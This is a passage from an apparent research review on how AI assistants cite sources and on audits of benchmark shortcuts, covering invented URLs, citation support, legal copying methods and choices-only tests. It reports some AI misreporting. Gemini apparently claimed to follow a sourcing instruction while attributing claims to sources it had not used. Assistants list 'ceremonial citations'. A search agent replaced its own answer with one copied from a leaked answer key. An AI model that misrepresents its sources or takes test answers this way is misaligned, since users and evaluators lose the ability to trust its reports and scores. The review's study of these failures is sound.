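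The EBU and BBC aren't sure of the cause, but they suggest that Gemini claimed to follow the instruction without doing so. This fits the examples, where the false attributions named CBC when the prompt asked for CBC and NPR when it asked for NPR. If the explanation is right, the model copied a name from its prompt and presented it as if it had come from research. Running the same questions without the instruction would be a simple way to check.

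### Whether a URL exists and where it came from

Whether a cited URL exists, whether it was in the model's context, and whether the page supports the claim are three separate questions.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the first question in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. (A deep research agent is an assistant that searches and reads in many steps before writing a long report.) They requested each cited address automatically and called it non-resolving if it returned an error or failed to connect. They didn't count "access forbidden" errors, which usually come from sites that block automated visitors. They then looked up the non-resolving addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called an address stale if the archive had a copy. Otherwise they called it hallucinated, meaning that the model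 had probably invented it.

They applied this to ten systems' answers to a set of 100 research queries. Between 3% and 13% of the URLs were invented by this definition, and between 5% and 18% were non-resolving. Five of the systems show the range:

| System | URLs checked | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
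| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their URLs than models with ordinary search do (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's agent produced 73% of the agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight models with ordinary search, so the result is better read as a problem with Gemini's agent than with agents in general.

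The study also tested three models, two of them newer, on a larger set of expert questions. Of 168,021 URLs, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 17.4% on healthcare questions. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so current rates may be quite different.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented URLs as lower bounds. But they acknowledge that some real pages could inflate these rates, because a page that the archive never saved would count as invented once it went offline.

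The second question, whether the address was in the context, is harder to answer because outsiders can't see the search results. Rao and colleagues argue that a stale address, one whose page is dead but has an archived copy, probably came from an out-of-date search index, which would mean that the model retrieved it. About 109 URLs from four OpenAI models failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them, which suggests that the models composed them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could also reproduce a dead address from its training data.

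*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They made 1,600 queries and chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The prompt contained the article's words but not its URL, so the tools had to find the URL by searching. They sometimes invented links and sometimes cited republished copies instead of the original article.

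Invented links can also mislead people about the publisher. In the news study, some pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on controversial topics.

### A checking tool and its limits

Rao and colleagues built a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether an address works and looks up failures in the archive. They gave it to three models as a tool, so each could check its URLs and replace the bad ones before it finished answering. On 435 questions, the reported rate of non-resolving URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

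These figures may be slightly too good. In a fuller breakdown in the same paper, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's URLs were classed as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented, or 2.4% in total. The breakdown covers all the URLs a model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of URLs, mostly because of paywalls and blocking. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

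The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged, through up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the URLs were still not live.

Rao and colleagues also propose allowing a model to cite only pages it has visited. They suspect that models blend patterns from several retrieved pages into plausible addresses that don't exist. Copying an address character for character prevents this. The software could keep a list of visited pages and reject any URL that isn't on it. The researchers haven't tested this. It should eliminate nearly all invented addresses, although some links would still stop working later.

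A rule that lets an assistant cite only pages it has visited would still allow citations that don't support the claim. When a Finnish broadcaster asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was, it answered that it was Francis, who had died in April. For one statement about him, it cited the Wikipedia article on the broadcaster. The article exists, and the model may well have copied its address from the search results, but it contains nothing about the Pope.

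Assistants also list pages they don't use. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity supplied nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, another broadcaster in the study, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

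### Whether the page supports the claim

Later audits of whether cited sources support the statements attached to them have produced very different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents and used GPT-5 to judge whether each source supported each statement. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the summaries that Google shows with its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 such summaries on medical questions and used a model called HallOumi to estimate whether the cited text supported each statement.

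| Audit | What it compared | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | each citation with its sentence | 74.5% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | each citation with its statement | 31% to 79%, depending on the system |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | each claim with every page the summary cites | 89% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | each medical statement with its own citations | 47%, or 57% after correction |

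The two audits of Google's summaries differ partly because they checked claims against different sets of pages. One let a claim pass if any page cited in the summary supported it, while the other required support from the pages attached to that statement, so citing the right page in the wrong place counted against the summary. The subject matter and checking methods also differed. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, and the corrected figure of 57% has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%. The medical audit could score only about half of the 24,060 statements, and another fifth were factual statements with no citation.

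An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false or invented. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages, while a cited page contradicted only 2.7%. Climate questions, which were mostly about the weather, had the highest rate of unsupported claims, at 48%. Google probably took the temperatures and wind speeds in those answers from its own data feeds but cited ordinary web pages. If so, the model had copied the right number from its context, and only the citation was wrong. The auditors also hadn't collected pages of user-written content, which inflated the total. If those pages supported every claim in question, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

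*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports 98,020 claims for what appears to be the same audit.

The results from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues suggest that citation accuracy depends heavily on the system around a model. GPT-5's citations were accurate 79.1% of the time in deep research mode and 31.4% with ordinary web search. The lower figure is well below any in the 2023 audit, but it isn't evidence that products have become worse, because more than half of the questions were one-sided debate prompts, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the GPT-5 judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

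### Quoting the right rule

The argument for copying is strong in law because a small change of wording can change the rule. In the news study, Gemini was asked about a British ban on disposable vapes and answered that buying them would become illegal, but the law banned selling and supplying them. Quoting the law would have avoided the error.

Courts may also need to know where an answer came from. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a model would have to do to assist judges in medical cases. Japanese judges must decide from the claims and evidence that the parties submit, and using private knowledge would infringe the parties' rights. Ishihara and colleagues therefore treat an answer from the model's training as unacceptable, even if it is correct, because the parties had no chance to contest its source. The paper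 proposes a design and reports no experiments.

Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, built a decoding method that deliberately copies legal text. It needs no training and works by changing next-token probabilities. They point out that legal writing reuses fixed phrases to keep their meaning precise. The near-total transcription reported in the counts of copied text above came from this method.

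First, it stores the model's internal state at every position in the supplied passages, along with the token that came next. At each step of the answer, it compares the current state with the stored ones. Tokens that followed similar states get a high copying probability. The method then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

*p*(token) = λ × *p*<sub>model</sub>(token) + (1 − λ) × *p*<sub>copy</sub>(token)

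The weight λ is exp(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction divided by its maximum possible value. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. When the model is certain, *H* is 0 and λ is 1, so the method doesn't interfere. When the model is as uncertain as possible, *H* is 1 and λ is about 0.37. The method also averages λ over recent steps to avoid sudden changes.

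Suppose a contract uses the word "terminate", but the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "end" and 0.35 to "terminate". If *H* is 0.2, λ is about 0.82. If the copying probabilities are 0.9 for "terminate" and 0 for "end", the mixed values are 0.45 for "terminate" and 0.37 for "end", so the answer uses the contract's term.

Santosh and colleagues tested the method with two 7-billion-parameter models on five legal datasets. They used AlignScore, a trained model that scores how well one text agrees with another. Correctness is agreement with a reference answer, and faithfulness is agreement with the supplied passages. The results for Mistral-7B were:

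| Dataset | Correctness, ordinary | Correctness, CoCoLex | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD (contracts) | 68.2 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 81.0 |
| OALQA (Australian law) | 41.4 | 49.8 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| ObliQA (Abu Dhabi financial rules) | 73.4 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| AQuAECHR (European human rights judgments) | 52.8 | 60.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| CLERC (US federal cases) | 42.4 | 58.1 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

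Both scores rose on every dataset. The other model, Saul-7B, had additional training on legal text but started from lower scores, and its correctness improved more on four of the five datasets. A human rights law expert rated answers to 25 AQuAECHR questions and gave CoCoLex 4.64 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.40 for ordinary output. CoCoLex took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long per token.

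These are good results for finding and reproducing legal text, but the tests made copying fairly safe. For the three datasets that would normally require searching a large collection, the researchers used the reference answers to preselect the relevant documents. In CUAD and ObliQA, the answers are passages taken straight from the source, so the task is mostly to copy the right one.

CLERC is a harder test because the model has to continue a judge's legal analysis, and Mistral's correctness improved most there. But AlignScore measures agreement with the judge's text and doesn't check whether the argument is valid. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle conflicting precedents or arguments that combine several sources.

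CoCoLex's design helps explain this limit, because the method copies more whenever the model is uncertain about the next word, whatever the reason. If the model is uncertain because an exception might apply, CoCoLex would still favour the documents' wording. This may be part of why it did so badly in Long and colleagues' tests of step-by-step answers while doing well here.

### Applying the rule to the facts

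A correct quotation can support a wrong decision. Ishihara and colleagues give an example involving dates. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent must use the medical knowledge of the time of treatment, but to decide whether the treatment caused the harm, it should use the latest knowledge available at the end of the hearings. An assistant could quote a current guideline perfectly and still be wrong about negligence, and a faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the error.

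Tests of statutory reasoning measure this step more directly by giving a model a statute and a set of facts. In 2023, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested GPT-3 on questions about US tax law, and it did better than earlier systems. They then invented simple statutes that the model couldn't have seen in training, and it did poorly even on straightforward questions about them. The wrong answers don't reveal why the model failed. It may have copied from the wrong clause or lost track of a definition. The results also come from GPT-3, which is far behind current models.

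Customer-service benchmarks test whether a model acts on a rule. In τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model receives a shop's or airline's policy and talks to a simulated customer. It can look up orders and make changes such as refunds or cancellations. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a model gets no credit for reciting the policy if it makes the wrong change. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail version, it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task less than a quarter of the time. Newer models score much higher.

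A failure on τ-bench could come from misapplying the policy, making a faulty database request or giving in to the customer, so the benchmark measures wrong actions without isolating copying. RGDT-Bench, described earlier, comes closer because it checks the grounds for each decision, but it still doesn't isolate it. A change-the-facts test could isolate copying by changing one clause of the policy and keeping the customer's request the same.

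Commercial legal research tools can fail both at citing the law and at applying it. They retrieve cases and statutes before answering, and some vendors have advertised them as free of invented citations. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but each still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The study didn't measure copying, and its hallucination rates combine misread law with misplaced citations.

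A lawyer who has the exact text of a provision can check a quotation of it in seconds. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and looking them up would have shown that they didn't exist. Checking whether a rule was applied correctly takes longer, because the lawyer has to compare each of its conditions with the client's facts. If the assistant supplies only the quotation, the lawyer has to do all of that work, and a conclusion on its own is hard to check.

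## Audits of how far shortcuts raise benchmark scores

Researchers can test a benchmark more thoroughly than they can test a commercial assistant, because they control the whole input and know the right answers. The usual audit removes something the task should require, such as the passage or the question, and measures how often a model still answers correctly. If the score stays well above chance, either the remaining text contains clues or the model has seen the test before. Such a score doesn't show that the model relies on those clues when it has the full input, and most disagreements about these audits are about that inference.

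### Word matching in reading tests

Word-matching programs, such as the one that scored 20% on SQuAD, rely almost entirely on lexical overlap. In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to measure how much of the search for an answer requires reading. They took 50 questions from each of six datasets, marked the sentences needed to answer them, and trained a simple classifier to find those sentences.

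The classifier used five features of each sentence. Four measured overlap with the question: the number of shared words, the length of the longest shared run, whether the sentence was the only one to contain some word from the question, and whether it was the only one to contain some two-word sequence from the question. The fifth was the sentence's position in the text.

For example, one question is about the 2010 population of a city identified only by its distance and direction from Marietta Air Force Station. A reader should learn from one passage that the city is Smyrna, Georgia, and then find its population in another. But only one sentence contains "2010", and it gives the population, so the answer can be found by matching the year without identifying the city.

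| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| NewsQA | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| ReCoRd | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| MultiRC | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| DROP | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

F1 here counts sentences instead of words. The classifier found more than half of the needed sentences on every dataset, but on most datasets it also picked many irrelevant ones. Its high score on DROP doesn't show that word matching is enough to answer the questions, because 68% of the sampled DROP questions also require arithmetic. The study measures how much word overlap helps in finding the evidence, which is only part of answering a question.

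Schlegel and colleagues also noticed that the datasets rarely punish word matching. Negation mattered in at most 4% of the sampled questions from any dataset, and they found no cases where a word like "almost" changed the answer. (Later tests, including edited passages and NoLiMa, supply misleading matches on purpose.)

### Multiple choice without the question

Most recent audits concern multiple-choice tests. Researchers show the model the answer options without the question and call its score choices-only accuracy. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tried this with four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers found no evidence that memorisation was responsible and suggested that the models might be inferring the question from the options.

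Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 older open models on six benchmarks. Without seeing the questions, Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of them, where guessing would give about 25%. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short text continues, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it. Scores without the questions stayed near chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options tend to be similar numbers or "true" and "false".

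To look for the cause, Cao and colleagues changed the options. Shuffling them made almost no difference, but replacing the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's choices-only accuracy from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU (a test of 57 academic and professional subjects) and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese test. They concluded that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on the test items and had memorized which answer went with each set of options.

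They then deliberately contaminated LLaMA-3-8B by training it on items from 15 subjects of CMMLU, another Chinese test. Its choices-only accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others. So memorisation can produce high scores, but the experiment doesn't show that it produced the scores of the released models. The replacement result may also have another explanation. A model can use three wrong answers written for the same question to guess what the question was, which it can't do with wrong answers borrowed from elsewhere.

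Cao and colleagues also removed every item that a model answered correctly without the question in at least two of four option orders. Scores on the remaining items were lower, by an average of 22.8 points on HellaSwag. This drop probably overstates the effect of shortcuts. A model that guesses at random will be right at least twice in four attempts about 26% of the time, so testing 17 models will remove many sound items. The remaining items tend to be those whose right answer looks implausible to the models, and scores on them would be lower even if no model had used a shortcut.

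Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained it on part of a benchmark and tested it on the rest. The last column of the table adjusts for guessing by giving the model's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain.

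| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |

Two of these benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and in the original version the right answer was often the odd one out. Its creators responded with a version that has only two options per question, but the classifier still reached 83%. GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, is easier to exploit than the original. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote the extra wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written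 options make the problem worse.

These figures measure how well a model trained on the same benchmark can tell right options from wrong ones without seeing the question. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after that training and 23% without it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question may not use clues in the options at all.

### Legal exams and the trouble with filtering

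One way to repair a benchmark is to delete the questions that a model can answer from the answer options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for prospective appeal judges. One question is about which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as real legal wording without reading the question.

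Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times without seeing the question, with the options in random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2 such items. Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times and gave the remaining 8,128 to other models.

Some models favour a particular position whatever the options contain, and this can look like a shortcut. To correct for it, Ovcharov calculated the score that a model's habit alone would earn:

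habit score = sum over positions of (how often the model picks the position) × (how often the right answer is there)

Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the items. Its habit score, the accuracy expected from picking each letter at its usual rate regardless of the content, was 28.7%. Its actual score was 29.2%, so the content of the options added almost nothing to its accuracy.

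| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Habit score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (did the filtering) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The filter worked against Haiku but left much that stronger models could exploit. Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the top four in the table beat their habit by more than about 3 points.

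A second check also showed that the two leading models in the first round of tests were using the content of the options. Ovcharov placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its four accuracies are the rates at which it picks each position, so they must add up to 1. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 2.01. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, scoring 12.2% with the right answer first and 65.0% with it last, but its total of 1.43 shows that it was using the content as well.

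Memorisation doesn't seem to explain these results. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model could hardly do this unless it had seen the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when the question was removed, neither model did better on the items whose hidden option it could reproduce than on the others. This goes against the explanation Cao and colleagues favour, though they studied older models and better-known benchmarks.

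The right answers also aren't just quotations from statutes. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of every option and found matches for 58.0% of the right options and 43.8% of the wrong ones. Choosing an option only when it was the sole match would answer 12.8% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. The stronger models apparently recognise which option sounds like valid law, a shortcut that still draws on some legal knowledge.

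How well models score without seeing the question depends more on the format of the options than on the subject. LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss law exams, has four-option questions with options like "i and iii", which only refer to numbered statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these without the question, slightly below chance. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, but the reason for the low scores is clear enough, because these options contain nothing for a model to recognise.

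### Choosing an option and restating it

None of these audits measures copied text, and overlap with the prompt can't be used to tell a clue-based choice from a reasoned one. A model that picks an option because it sounds right may reply with a single letter, while a model that has worked the problem out may restate the option in full.

Restated options create a practical problem, because a program usually has to extract the choice from the reply. Suppose the refund question has the options "A) full refund" and "B) store credit", and a model writes, "A ignores the exception for sale items, so the answer is B." A program that takes the first letter wrongly records A. If the model writes "B, because A ignores the exception", a program that takes the last letter makes the same mistake. Ovcharov's program looked for a phrase like "Answer:" before trying either rule. Someone who reran part of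 the study found that the program applied the wrong rule to one reply in 600, so the effect on the scores was tiny.

Extracting a model's answers is harder when several options are correct, because a program can't stop at the first one it finds. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 such questions. Xu and colleagues asked models to put their selections in a fixed data format, then matched these to the options, exactly or approximately. Extraction failed in fewer than 3% of cases for the larger models, and those cases were handled by another model and human labellers. It failed more than 5% of the time for smaller models, so Xu and colleagues used the probabilities of the first output token instead.

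Approximate matching could count an option as selected when a model had restated it only to reject it. If this had happened often, the models would have appeared to select too many options. Nearly all of them selected too few, so this error probably didn't distort the results much.

### When the model works out the question

A model that sees only the answer options might also succeed by inferring the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for this in models' written reasoning. They gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

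The researchers classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces on ARC. Some were shallow; in one trace, the model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the model recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question (such as rabbits eating mice), or guessed the question and answered it. The guessed questions matched the real ones in 83% of successful cases and 9% of failures on ARC, compared with 77% and 13% on MMLU.

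These percentages cover only traces in which the model guessed a question, so they don't mean that 83% of all successes came from inference. The low rate among failures is unsurprising, because a model that settles on the wrong option will usually have imagined a question to which that option is the answer. The 83% is better evidence, because a model could choose the right option and still guess the wrong question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger can't rule out that models partly remembered the questions, although no guess matched the original word for word. They also can't be sure that the traces reflect how the models chose, although three checks found the traces broadly consistent with the answers.

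Trace analysis can help repair a question. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

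Subtracting choices-only accuracy from the ordinary score can understate a model's real ability. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and the options give away the answer to 20 of them. Without the questions, a model gets those 20 right and correctly guesses a quarter of the other 80, so it scores 40. With the questions, it gets the same 20 right and 65 of the others, so it scores 85. Subtracting the scores gives 45, even though the model correctly answered 65 questions whose options didn't give away the answer.

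What matters is how many of the 20 giveaway questions the model would have answered correctly if the options had given nothing away.

| Correct answers among the 20, without giveaways | Total score without giveaways | Points due to giveaways |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (pure guessing) | 70 | 15 |
| 16 | 81 | 4 |
| 20 | 85 | 0 |

The two original scores, 40 and 85, are the same in every row. We can tell from them that giveaways add at most 15 points here (the choices-only score minus chance), but not how much they actually add. A capable model will often know the answers to the giveaway questions anyway. If it answers some of them by inferring the question from the choices, the shortcut adds even less.

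A better measurement keeps the question and changes the options. Ovcharov did this with 197 of the legal questions, replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, but its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, so most of its ordinary score didn't depend on the clues. However, the new options introduced a different clue. Models that couldn't see the question now tended to avoid the right answer, and anyone could exploit this by choosing an option the model hadn't picked.

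To count only the questionable successes, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, had three strong models answer each item without the question and guess what the question was. The tool flagged a shortcut if the models solved the item by majority vote but the guess didn't match the real question. The judging model, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 82% of a sample of 271 items.

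Across 12 benchmarks, the tool flagged between 4% and 23% of items. The largest correction was on TruthfulQA, where models answered 83% of items correctly from the choices alone but the tool flagged 6%. When ten models were also given the questions, they averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking and changed each model's overall score by at most half a percentage point.

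This is the most direct evidence on how much shortcuts in the options inflate scores, and it suggests that they inflate current models' scores very little. But the flags are rough. The BenchMarker study reports a shortcut rate for HellaSwag of 14% in its main audit and 31% in a comparison with GoldenSwag. The tool also flags a model that uses factual knowledge to eliminate false options, as long as it fails to guess the question. Conversely, a model that remembers the test could reproduce the question and avoid being flagged. This matters most for TruthfulQA, because 47% of its items were online, the highest share of the 12 benchmarks.

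### Finding the answer key by searching

A model that can search the web may retrieve a test question together with its answer and copy the answer into its reply. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Ordinary contamination happens during training, but here the answer enters the context during the test. Because the page repeats the question, the surface cue is about as strong as it could be.

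Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name or abbreviation.

| Benchmark | Questions affected |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult expert-written questions) | 3.4% |
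| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one log, an agent calculated its own answer but used the one in the dataset instead. Most of the copies of the data came from third parties who had re-uploaded it without the original access restrictions.

Questions that lead to a dataset might be easier, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, a fall of that size changes the score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. That could still matter at the top of a leaderboard, where models may be a point or two apart.

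The detection method could overcount or undercount copies of a benchmark. It looked for "hle" in the address to find copies of Humanity's Last Exam, so a Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address would also have counted, and it didn't check that the page showed the relevant question. It missed every copy on sites other than Hugging Face. When the researchers restricted searches to pages from before a benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below their usual level, which suggests that newer pages also helped. Some of those pages may have contained legitimate information, and Perplexity's date filter doesn't exclude every newer page.

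The rates shouldn't be applied to other products. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the dataset previews. The tests date from May and June 2025, and search tools may have changed a good deal since.

### Free-text answers

The simplest way to prevent a model from exploiting the answer options is not to show them. The model then answers in its own words, which makes grading harder because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging a reply without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to answer the question itself.

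Researchers compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can verify. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the program's verdicts. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Grading method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
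| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and program results differed, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer by itself. Shortcuts may not explain all of these cases, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and seeing the options lets a model notice that its own result isn't listed and try again. The gap between the two formats is therefore another upper limit on what shortcuts contribute.

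Changing the format also changed the ranking of several models, whereas removing the items BenchMarker flagged did not. Both findings can be true because producing an answer is a different skill from recognising one, and some models are relatively better at recognising.

Answer matching doesn't suit questions that make no sense without their options or that have too many correct answers for one reference. For example, if a task asks for any graph that contains a cycle, it is easier to check the reply directly than to compare it with an example. Chandak and colleagues therefore filtered MMLU-Pro and GPQA before applying answer matching to them. On those two benchmarks, recent models used for matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

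Requiring free-text answers removes the clues in multiple-choice options, but a model can still copy from a passage or a retrieved page. If the copied words agree with the reference answer, a model that grades by comparing the two will mark them as correct.

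## Reading-comprehension tests in which word matches mislead

The audits above withhold text from a model. Another kind of test gives the model both the passage and the question, but changes which sentence shares words with the question without changing the right answer. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on the shared words.

In the refund example, where a customer returns a sale item after 10 days, a tester could reword "Sale items receive store credit" as "Discounted goods earn store credit", which removes the words it shares with the question. The tester could also add a distractor, "Gift items returned after 10 days receive a voucher", which shares more words with the question than either original sentence. The answer is store credit in both cases. Ho and colleagues distinguish such edits from ones that change the answer, like those in the change-the-facts test.

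A fall in the score can have causes other than word matching. The model may fail to connect discounted goods with sale items, or it may miss the relevant sentence in a long document. The edit may also have made the question ambiguous, as the gift sentence does if the customer could have received the sale item as a present. The strength of the evidence for word matching depends on which of these causes the researchers ruled out.

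### Distractor sentences in SQuAD

Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced the method in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Their program took a SQuAD question, replaced some of its names, numbers and adjectives, and combined the result with a made-up answer to form a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar, and the statement was added to the passage. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. A leading model of the time changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the passage gained a sentence stating that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

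Adding a distractor sentence lowered the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75% to 36%. When a model that had been right became wrong, it nearly always took its new answer from the added sentence, so the distractors were misleading models and not just confusing them. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because Jia and Liang wrote several distractors for each question and counted the worst result. With one distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2%.

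### Training on questions with shortcuts

The models that Jia and Liang tested were trained on SQuAD, where matching words is usually enough to answer a question. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied how the share of such questions in the training data affects what a model learns.

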